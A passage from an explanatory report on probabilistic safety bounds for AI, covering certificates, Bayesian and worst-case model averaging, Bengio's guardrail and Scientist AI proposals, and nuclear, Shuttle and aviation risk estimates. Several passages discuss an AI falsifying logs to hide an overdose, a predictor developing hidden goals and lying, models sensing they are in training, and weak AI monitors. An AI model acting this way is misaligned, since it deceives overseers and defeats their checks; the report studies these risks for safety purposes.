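| Learned certificate with a probability | Sound within the model | 5 state variables, failure at most 5% | 32 hours |
| Monotone certificate | Proof of safety within the model | 13,659 state variables | 13 minutes |
| Tests without a failure | 95% confidence, under test conditions | Any system that people can run | 3 million trials for a limit of 1 in a million |
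| Compact proof | Sound for the stated inputs | A small transformer that picks the largest number | Grows steeply as the bound tightens |
| Rare-output estimate | May be too high or too low | A four-layer language model | 65,536 runs per estimate |

None of the certificates in the table covers a language-model agent, an AI that carries out tasks by using software tools. Nobody has a short list of numbers that describes such an agent's state, and its surroundings include websites and people. The networks in the last two rows are also tiny compared with commercial models. In practice, then, bounds for agents come from testing. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without causing harm, the limit on its rate of harm is 1 in 1,000 per task. For an agent doing 10,000 tasks a day, that allows ten harmful tasks daily. If each test task cost a dollar, a limit of 1 in a million would cost $3 million and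 1 in a billion would cost $3 billion.

Even those limits apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people will try to break an AI's defences, and may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were. If only one request in a million causes harm, an attacker who can guess what it looks like can find it in fewer than a million attempts.

Certificates can be used without understanding the agent. Alavi and colleagues' proofs hold for every sequence of inputs within a stated range, whether the inputs come from the weather or from an AI. If an agent can affect a power grid only through a few settings, and engineers have proved a model of the grid safe for every permitted combination of them, the grid in the model is safe however the agent behaves. The pump's limiter works for the same reason. This protects only against harm done through the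 modelled settings, and an agent with an internet connection has many other ways to cause harm.

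## When the world model is uncertain: Bayesian and worst-case bounds

Every bound so far on the pump and the drug level assumes a single model. Engineers often have several models that fit their evidence and can't yet tell which is right. They can average over the models, weighting each by how likely it is to be true, or use the worst figure any of them gives.

Suppose the pump's engineers have three models of their patients.

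| Model | Weight | Chance of a dangerous overdose per pump per year | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clearance stays normal | 0.90 | 1 in a million | 0.0000009 |
| B: clearance sometimes drops during an illness | 0.09 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000009 |
| C: a common second drug blocks clearance | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to about 0.00101, so the average is roughly 1 in 1,000. The worst case is 1 in 10, about a hundred times higher. The calculation uses the argument-failure formula with three cases instead of two.

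Statisticians call the averaging approach Bayesian. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, and the worst-case approach suits it. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to handle both kinds of uncertainty.

Model C accounts for 99% of the average. If the engineers cut its weight from 1% to 0.1%, the average falls to about 1 in 9,000, so the result depends heavily on a number that somebody may have guessed. The worst case doesn't depend on the weights, but it does depend on which models are included. Adding a model in which every pump kills its patient raises the worst case to 1.

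Evidence also affects the average and the worst case differently. As with the flawed safety argument, a clean record quickly lowers model C's weight, which drops below 1 in a million after 100 independent pump-years without an overdose. The average falls to about 1 in 100,000, most of which now comes from model B. The worst case stays at 1 in 10 unless the engineers have a rule for dropping a model.

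### A range for the drug level

The worst case is easy to combine with the certificate method. In the earlier example, the drug level rose each hour with probability 0.40 and otherwise fell, and the function 1.5^x gave an upper bound of 1.7% on the chance of it ever rising by 10 units. Suppose the engineers know only that the probability of a rise is between 0.40 and 0.45.

They can use the function (0.55/0.45)^x, which is about 1.222^x. Its average stays the same from hour to hour if the upward probability is 0.45, and falls by 2% an hour if it is 0.40. The average never rises for any probability in the range, even if the probability changes every hour. At x = 10 the function is about 7.4, so the chance of ever getting there is at most 1/7.4, or about 13%.

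If the range is 0.40 to 0.50, the same method gives (0.50/0.50)^x, which is 1 everywhere, so the bound is 1 and is uninformative. No other function would give a lower bound, because a level that rises and falls with equal probability will eventually reach 10. If the engineers instead treated 0.40 and 0.50 as equally likely, they would report a 51% probability of reaching 10.

More data can narrow the range. If the level rose in 40% of 2,400 observed hours, the usual 95% interval is about 0.38 to 0.42, and the bound at 0.42 is 4%. That result holds only with 95% confidence, because it combines a sound bound with a statistical claim about the range.

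### Credal sets and infra-Bayesianism

Statisticians call a set of probability distributions like this one a credal set. Peter Walley built a general theory on the idea in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In Walley's account, a person's uncertainty about an event need not be a single number. For example, given the range 0.40 to 0.45, a cautious person would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the drug level ever reaches 10 for up to 1.7 cents, sell it for 13.4 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. The upper price corresponds to the safety bound, which here is a probability of at most 0.134 that the drug level ever reaches 10.

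To learn from evidence, the engineers apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. This can fail if the set is too wide. If they allow C's starting weight to be anything between 0 and 1, then however many clean pump-years they collect, some starting weight was close enough to 1 to leave C nearly certain, so the upper probability stays at 1 in 10. If they cap C's starting weight at 50%, 100 clean pump-years reduce that weight to at most 0.003%. To learn, the engineers therefore need at least a rough opinion about the weights, which the worst-case approach was supposed to avoid.

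Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, extends this to agents that learn while they act. Each hypothesis is a credal set, and the agent chooses the plan with the best worst-case result. A hypothesis can therefore be incomplete, such as "the level rises in at most 45% of hours, and anything else may happen." The real world fits this hypothesis as long as the 45% limit holds. The agent can weight many such partial hypotheses and learn which ones continue to hold.

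The theory also fixes a fault in the simple method of updating. The distribution that is worst before an observation may not be worst afterwards, so a cautious agent can abandon a plan it earlier had good reason to commit to. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One measures how well the distribution predicted what has happened so far, and the other measures how well the plan would have done if something else had happened.

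Partial hypotheses help most where nobody can write a full model. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's work as one mathematical way to include people in a world model without predicting what they will do. But the resulting bound has to allow for the worst behaviour the hypothesis doesn't rule out, which for people can be very bad.

### Keeping only the plausible models

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for a rule between averaging over theories and assuming the worst case. They picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule that member. Always following the most frightened member is safe, as long as one member is right. Since some members are more plausible than others, the committee should follow the most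 frightened member who is still plausible.

One version of the bound holds for independent data, such as readings from many unrelated patients. It multiplies each model's weight by the chance of harm under that model, then uses the chance of harm from whichever model has the largest product. After enough data, that figure is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The proof is that with enough data the true model has the largest weight, so another model can have the largest product only if the chance of harm under it is higher than the true one.

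Of the three pump models, C has the largest product, so the bound is 1 in 10. The rule switches to B once C's weight falls below about 1 in 11,000. But the theorem doesn't include a formula for how much data is enough, so the guarantee is asymptotic.

The other version drops the independence assumption, which is unrealistic for an AI whose actions affect what it sees next. It uses the certificate argument again, because the reciprocal of the true model's weight never rises on average when the data come from that model. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 1/3. For its weight ever to fall to 1/60, the reciprocal would have to climb from 3 to 60, which has probability at most 3/60, or 5%. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δ times its starting value.

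The engineers can therefore discard models with very low weight without much risk of discarding the true one. The exact rule keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all heavier models. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the models kept. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at all times.

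For the pump, A always stays, because its weight is 100% of its own total. B stays if α is at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. C stays if α is at most 0.01/1, or 0.01. The last column of the table applies if all three models started with a weight of 1/3.

| Cut-off α | Models kept | Bound | Highest confidence the theorem supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | A, B and C | 1 in 10 | As high as wanted, if α is small enough |
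| Above 0.01, up to 0.091 | A and B | 1 in 10,000 | Just under 97% |
| Above 0.091 | A only | 1 in a million | Just under 73% |

A small change in α can change the answer a thousandfold. At 95% confidence, with α at 0.016, the hospital could report 1 in 10,000, while at 99% it would have to report 1 in 10. The engineers must choose α before they see the data. If they look at the weights and then choose the cut-off that just excludes C, the theorem no longer applies.

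A model with a small weight can still be the true one, and the 5% allows for that. If C is true, the hospital's bound of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times too low. Counting a failure of the bound as certain harm, as the nuclear engineers did, would give an overall figure of just over 5%, which is too high to be useful to a hospital that wanted 1 in 10,000.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features that were either present or absent, and pulling it gave one point for each present feature that was on a hidden list, plus random noise. The AI knew every arm's features and had to work out the list from the points it received. All 1,024 possible lists were equally likely at the start.

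If a single payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. The arms that paid best were therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. A guardrail estimated the chance that pulling each arm would cause an explosion and blocked any arm whose estimate exceeded a set limit. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail, including a "cheating" one with access to the hidden list.

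With a strict limit, the cheating guardrail and the one that averaged over all the lists both allowed almost no explosions, though the AI generally earned less with the averaging one. With the limit at 10% per pull, even the cheating guardrail allowed frequent explosions. The limit applies to each pull separately, so an AI that took a 10% risk every time would have a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 pulls.

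The results for the cut-off rule depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the rule blocked few arms and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it kept so many lists with high explosion risks that it blocked nearly every arm, so the AI was safe but earned very little. With α in between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the cut-off rule with a small α, although its assumptions did not hold in this game.

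Each list started with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem required α below about 1 in 20,000 for 95% confidence. At larger values the bound still held more often than the theorem guaranteed, but that good overall record came from less dangerous arms. When Bengio and colleagues looked only at arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually produced an estimate that was too low. A guardrail can therefore be right most of the time and still be wrong mainly about the actions it is meant to stop.

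The game's setup also helped every method, because the true list was always among the 1,024 candidates and a computer could calculate the weight of each one exactly.

The cut-off rule has an advantage over averaging when someone, or the AI itself, might tamper with the evidence. Suppose harm means an overdose in one model and an overdose recorded in the hospital's log in another. As long as the log is accurate, the two models predict the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the first has a weight of 1%, averaging gives only a 1% probability of harm to an action that hides an overdose by falsifying the log. If α is small enough, the cut-off rule keeps both models, and the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

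### Scientist AI

Bengio wants to build this kind of guardrail for AI agents in general. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own. It would have a world model that generates theories and a neural network that answers questions by averaging over them. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action will do harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

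The averaging also applies to instructions. If an order has two plausible readings and an action is harmful under one of them, the system would include that reading in its estimate of harm instead of assuming the other is correct.

Simpler theories start with more weight. Each extra bit (a single 0 or 1) in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory 20 bits longer than its rival starts about a million times lighter. This makes the condition on α hard to meet. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen characters of text, its starting weight is around 10⁻³⁰, and for 95% confidence α would have to be smaller still. The system would have to keep a huge number of theories that predict harm until the data ruled them out. This can happen fairly fast when theories disagree. Each observation that the true theory predicts twice as well as a rival halves the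 rival's relative weight, and about 105 such observations would be enough to rule it out. Theories that differ from the true one only about disasters nobody has seen would remain indefinitely.

Bengio and colleagues expect the answers to improve with more computing power, because their training method has a single best solution, the exact weighted average. But the network has to find the good theories first. They compare this to searching for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where you could miss one unless you visited every spot. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least doesn't miss those, and widening the safety margin where the network's estimates are rough.

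Bengio founded LawZero, a Montréal non-profit launched in June 2025, to develop AI that is safe by design (LawZero, 2025). *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported in January that Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

LawZero's formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), followed in July. It addresses the worry that a network trained to predict might develop hidden goals and lie to further them. To guard against this, the training data distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards an answer for its effects on the world.

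They then prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Some share of randomly initialized predictors with about the same training error would be dangerous, and R is the largest value of that share across all error levels. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together, and that C is modest because nothing in training favours such a pattern. These are good reasons, but the strength of the guarantee depends on them, because the theorem does not give a value for R or C.

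"Dangerous" here means harmful as judged by the exact weighted average over theories, not by the true state of the world. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes due to too little data, misuse by people, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards is, they write, "not settled by our theorems". LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the result a formal case and "not an absolute guarantee", and describes experiments that could test the assumptions.

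LawZero has also found in experiments that existing language models could detect and locate deliberate disturbances to their internal calculations, often perfectly. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to tell that it is in training, much as it might recognize a test. Critics object that other companies' systems are improving so fast that a Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

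### When the true model is missing

All of these methods assume that the truth is among the models considered. When engineers average over models, the weights on the listed models add up to 1, so a model that nobody thought of gets no weight. Both theorems about the pump models require the true model to have a starting weight above zero, and a credal set is useful only if it contains the true distribution.

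Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a simple example of what happens when the true model is left out, which also applies to the drug level. Suppose the engineers consider only two models, in which the level rises each hour with probability 0.4 or 0.6, but the true probability is 0.5. They give the models equal weight and watch for 100 hours. If the level rises 45 times and falls 55 times, an ordinary result, the weight of the 0.4 model climbs to 98%. The weighted average of the two models' predictions then gives a 3.4% chance of a further rise of 10 units, although such a rise is certain to happen eventually.

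More data make this worse. After 10,000 hours, an imbalance of 100 between rises and falls is typical, and it puts the odds at about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one wrong model. Later the imbalance reverses, and the engineers become just as sure of the other wrong model. These reversals never stop. The cut-off rule doesn't help, because any practical α discards the model with less weight, and about half the time that is the model that predicted danger.

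One remedy is to widen the set. If the engineers allow every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the set includes the true value and their weights concentrate near 0.5, but the resulting bound is vacuous. If they control the system, they can do better by changing its design. Suppose patients may clear the drug at any rate between k/2 and k. If the limiter caps the pump at half its old maximum rate, the earlier proof holds for every patient in that range, including the one with failing kidneys. However, the concentration in a patient with normal clearance can then never exceed half the dangerous level, which may not be enough to relieve the pain.

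The engineers could also add an entry for "none of the above", give it a weight of, say, 0.1%, and assume that harm is certain in that case. The nuclear engineers made the same worst-case assumption, and this weight is as hard to justify as their level of doubt was.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend run-time checks for signs that the real world is outside the set of models. Suppose the engineers believe that the drug level has a probability between 0.40 and 0.45 of rising each hour, but for one patient it is 0.6. They can keep a score that starts at 1, multiply it by 4/3 after each rise and by 8/11 after each fall, and sound an alarm when it reaches 20. If their range is right, the score never rises on average, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long they watch. For the patient at 0.6, the alarm takes roughly 70 hours on average, but the drug level takes an average of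 only 50 hours to rise by 10. Lowering the alarm threshold to 5 would cut the average wait to under 40 hours, but up to a fifth of patients within the expected range could set it off.

Here the engineers would do better to watch the level itself and stop the pump at 8, because they know which quantity is dangerous and can measure it. Checks on the model are for dangers that nobody has identified, and those are slower to show up.

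Short deployments limit how much can go wrong before someone checks again. With an upward probability of up to 0.50, the bound on the chance of a rise of 10 units is 1 over all time, but 4.3% over 24 hours and 0.34% over 12 hours. If the hospital restarts the pump every 12 hours, and only once the level is back at its starting value, the chance is at most 0.7% over a whole day and at most 19% over 30 days.

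The approach also assumes that harm stops when the deployment does. A pump delivers no more drug after it switches off, but software that an AI agent wrote during an approved hour may keep running for years.

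## How numerical risk estimates have fared in practice

For about fifty years, engineers in other industries have used models to calculate the probability of rare disasters, and some of those disasters have since happened. Most of their figures were estimates, not sound bounds, but both cover only the causes included in the model.

### Nuclear reactors

Early risk figures for reactors came mostly from judgement. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute around 1970 over how often a reactor would fail to shut down after an ordinary fault. General Electric, which built reactors, claimed the odds were less than 1 in 400 trillion. The regulator's staff thought 1 in 1,000 was reasonable, and experts in three countries gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the regulator, accused the company of using "fake probabilities".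 The consultant who had raised the problem took into account that a single defect could disable every backup at once, and such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, or WASH-1400, tried to calculate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure of individual parts. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led nearly 60 experts, who drew "fault trees" to trace how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies could combine into an accident. They predicted one core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, per 20,000 reactor-years. Critics attacked the study's data and calculations, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) partly rejected it in 1979.

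The partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened the same year. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared these accidents with the prediction, using about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. They counted Fukushima once, but three of its reactors melted, so the third row of the table counts each one separately.

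| What counts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima only, as the one accident from a risk the study had covered | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| All three accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| All five melted reactors | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, over the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |

The top row tests only whether the study was right about the accidents on its list. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments let a small fault grow into a core melt, a sequence the study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analysts did not then model. People living near a reactor want to know the total risk, including causes that nobody listed. The bottom row probably overstates that total, because the period it covers ends around the time of an accident.

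Someone defending the study could exclude Chernobyl because the prediction was for US reactors, and Three Mile Island because its type of reactor was not among the designs examined, according to the forum post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*. Each exclusion is reasonable, but with enough of them, no accident could contradict the prediction. Three accidents are also too few to settle whether the prediction was right. If the rate were exactly 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years.

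The study was more useful as a guide to weaknesses. Wellock credits it with identifying those that led to the Three Mile Island accident, and this restored its reputation. Engineers later found problems it had underrated, such as failing seals on coolant pumps and links between supposedly separate systems. In a later study of five plants, the NRC advised caution about any estimate of core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because such analyses could still be missing something.

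### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one in 68. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger loss, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

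NASA's estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle changed after the Challenger accident. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA director who gave the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000, and reports that a study just after the accident found 1 in 78. Benjamin and colleagues list a 1998 analysis that estimated 1 in 234. The last column of the table shows the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights under each estimate.

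| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| NASA before Challenger, according to its director | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Analysis of 1998 | 1 in 234 | 11% |
| Engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Study just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 52% |

Two accidents are enough to discredit the first two figures, but they say little about which of the others is best.

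The managers' figure came from an argument rather than a faulty model. NASA officials reasoned that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) lists NASA's resistance to probabilistic analysis among the causes of the accident.

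Officials also misread their evidence about the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints, one of which failed on Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded these seals by up to a third of their radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

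Feynman's own method for the main engines shows how to allow for causes that nobody has listed. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that at least one surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the problems engineers already knew about. NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000 in total.

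As the Shuttle programme was ending, NASA recalculated the risk of its early flights using what it had since learned. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reports a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. Benjamin and colleagues, drawing on the same research, give 1 in 12 for the first flight. At the rates Pearlman reports, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and had about a 25% chance of losing no more than one. Even the engineers who estimated 1 in 100 were too optimistic by a factor of about ten for those flights.

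The recalculated figures are also estimates, made by people who knew how both accidents had happened. Benjamin and colleagues removed that knowledge from the model and found that a thorough analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of its true value. That estimate would have been far more useful than 1 in 100,000.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the Shuttle's risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights and fell in steps after the accidents, when engineers knew what to fix. Some changes made the Shuttle less safe. According to Benjamin and colleagues, when NASA changed how it applied foam insulation to the fuel tank to avoid using Freon, the total risk rose by about 80% because more debris struck the Shuttle. Foam from the tank later caused the loss of Columbia.

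### Airliners

The aviation limit of 1 in a billion per hour applies to each kind of catastrophic system failure on an airliner. It comes from allowing one accident from system failures per 10 million hours and assuming that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically.

It is hard to tell where this requirement has been met. If the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year and a particular failure has caused no crash in 20 years, those billion hours can only support a limit of 3 crashes per billion hours by the 3/n rule, and they are spread across many different designs. The requirement's effect on design is clearer, because no single sensor or computer is that reliable and manufacturers have to install several.

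The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review (FAA, 2022) lists the reliance on one sensor among the safety issues, along with MCAS's ability to reset itself and repeat its command. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, according to Reuters.

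Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of these aircraft in the 22 months before the second crash. Even if all of them had flown day and night, they would have completed less than 6.5 million hours. Two crashes in that time is a rate of at least one per 3.25 million hours, about 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

That limit had never applied to MCAS, however, because Boeing rated its failure as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a false command. Regulators allow less serious failures to be more frequent. In the crashes, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, and the pilots had to work out what was wrong while the nose kept going down. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as saying that the crews "did not react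 in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator test before the crashes in which one of Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond, with a result that he considered "catastrophic".

Because Boeing had written its assumption down, the NTSB could identify exactly what was wrong with the assessment and recommend how to test such assumptions. This is a benefit of an explicit model, but nobody checked the assumption properly until 346 people had died.

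### Failures that happen together

Engineers now include dependent failures in their models, which can greatly raise the estimated risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a set of NASA workshop slides (Boyer, 2017), gives the example of two valves that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in a million. But records of similar parts suggest that about 4.7% of failures have a cause that also affects the other valve, such as an installation error. That adds 47 in a million, making the total 48 times as high.

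With three valves, the calculation that assumes independent failures gives 1 in a billion, while the same allowance gives about 47 in a million, which is 47,000 times higher. A finer model that treats the third valve separately lowers this to 26 in a million. The third valve therefore improves safety by less than a factor of two, whereas the independence assumption implied a thousandfold improvement.

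Human causes of failure are harder to include in risk estimates. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed more than fifty failures, mostly of rockets and spacecraft, and found that human mistakes caused most of them, while the usual methods concentrate on hardware. In 1999, a rocket left a satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had typed a 0 instead of a 1 in an exponent and several checks missed it. Williams and colleagues instead scored a rocket programme on its human weaknesses and predicted a failure rate of 4.5%, where the actual rate was 6.7%. This is a good result, but it is a single test on a programme that had already finished.

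Boyer mentions the common advice to trust the ranking of risks in an analysis more than the total. In one of his examples, engineers proposed changing a spacecraft to prevent failures that turned out to rank 54th and 234th, while the top two risks accounted for 20% of the total. The change would also have added a new way to lose the mission, so the analysts recommended spending the money elsewhere. A ranking like this is useful even if every probability is five times too low, but it can't include a cause nobody thought of.

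### How far this carries over to AI

Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to a new system's calculated risk to cover unknown or underrated causes. The margin is about equal to the calculated risk for familiar technology developed without much time pressure, about four times the calculated risk for new technology developed in a hurry, and up to nine times under extreme pressure. Most of their data come from rockets, and they don't discuss AI. Advanced AI systems seem to belong near the top of this scale, which would put their true risk at five to ten times the calculated figure. The pump's bound of 1 in a million would become 5 to 10 in a million.

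Even that probably understates the error in very small estimates. The multipliers come from systems with calculated risks between roughly 1 in 10 and 1 in 20,000. An overlooked cause, like a flaw in a safety argument, matters most when the stated risk is tiny. If the overlooked cause has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a calculated risk of 1 in a billion is too low by a factor of 100,000. The NRC's warning about figures below 1 in 100,000 therefore matters more for AI than the factor of four to ten for reactors.

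Benjamin and colleagues drop the margin only after at least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off. An AI system can complete 125 tasks in minutes, but flights alone did not make rockets safer. Their failure rates halved about every 40 flights because rocket makers found and removed the cause of each failure. An AI's failures may go unnoticed or be impossible to explain. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a new model may not be equivalent to the old one.

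AI developers also lack records like those behind Boyer's 4.7%. If one AI monitors another and both learned from much the same data, they could share far more than 4.7% of their mistakes. The monitor would then add little, just as a second argument for the pump's safety adds little if it shares the first one's flaw.

The 737 MAX is the closest parallel, because plans for using AI safely often rely on a person to notice a problem and step in. The pump's bound also relied on this. It included a probability of 0.4 in a million for a wrong entry that nobody notices, which depends on how alert the nurses are. If nurses were ten times more likely to miss an error on a ward where many alarms were sounding, the three fault probabilities would add up to 4.5 in a million instead of 0.9.

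## How much risk is acceptable: harm bounds and explicit risk tolerance

Even if everyone trusted the pump's bound, the hospital would still have to decide whether 1 in a million was low enough. A proof that overdoses are impossible doesn't raise this question, because anyone who accepts its assumptions expects no overdoses. But a hospital that relies on the bound accepts that up to one such pump in a million may harm a patient each year. A risk tolerance is the probability and severity of harm that someone has decided to accept.

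Proofs involve a judgement too, since doctors had to choose L, the concentration that counts as dangerous. They did not have to decide how often a patient's level could acceptably exceed L, which cannot be settled by calculation. In the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI, that decision is built into the permissible set, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that society would make it.

### What a tolerance has to specify

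"One in a million" means little unless we know which harm it refers to, per what unit, over what period and for whom. The table shows the pump's bound in several units, next to the figure of 1 in 1,000 that the engineers reached when they allowed for the possibility that the safety argument might be flawed. The table assumes that each pump treats 50 patients a year and that the hospital withdraws a pump after any overdose.

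| Unit | Bound of 1 in a million | Risk of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A million pumps, one year | 1 expected overdose | 1,000 expected overdoses |
| A hospital with 100 pumps, one year | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| One pump, ten years | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| One patient, one treatment (average) | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50,000 |

A patient might reasonably accept a 1 in 50,000 risk for good pain relief, while a regulator looking at the same pumps would see a thousand overdoses a year. The last row is also an average, and a frail patient may face a much higher risk. Some rules account for such differences. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

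That example comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which reviewed limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other fields to see what AI companies and regulators could learn. It found no good general guidance on how to set a limit, but identified choices that every limit involves.

How strict a risk limit is depends partly on which causes of harm it counts. US rules for rocket launches used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, so the total allowed risk hardly changed. A combined limit of 30 in a million would have been three times as strict as the old rules.

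The period and the place are harder to choose for AI. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but a group that used an AI system to develop a biological weapon might need several years, so the limit would not cover its attack. US nuclear regulators can set a limit for the area around a reactor, but an AI company serves customers all over the world, so the harm could happen anywhere.

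A limit also needs a baseline. If nurses working without the AI caused 20 overdoses per million pump-years, AI-controlled pumps at the bound would prevent 19 of them. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the absolute increase in risk that AI causes. They point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

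### Limits in other fields

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 safety goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit came to about 5 in 10 million a year. The NRC assessed this individual risk for people within one mile of the plant, and the risk to the population within 50 miles. It uses the goals mainly to decide whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

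Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, popularized a system with two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. The operator must make any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the limits are a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of death per year.

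Suppose a better sensor costs £100 per pump per year and lowers the annual risk of a fatal overdose from 11 in a million to 1 in a million. Fitting it to a million pumps would cost £100 million a year and prevent ten deaths a year, or £10 million per death prevented. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor costs five times its benefit, and they have to decide whether that is grossly disproportionate. Critics of the system complain about this vagueness, and some also think it discourages innovation.

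Neither system settles what to do about accidents that kill many people at once. Regulators often assess these with a graph that plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N. A line on the graph marks the highest frequency they will accept for each N. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a "societal risk curve" of this kind for AI.

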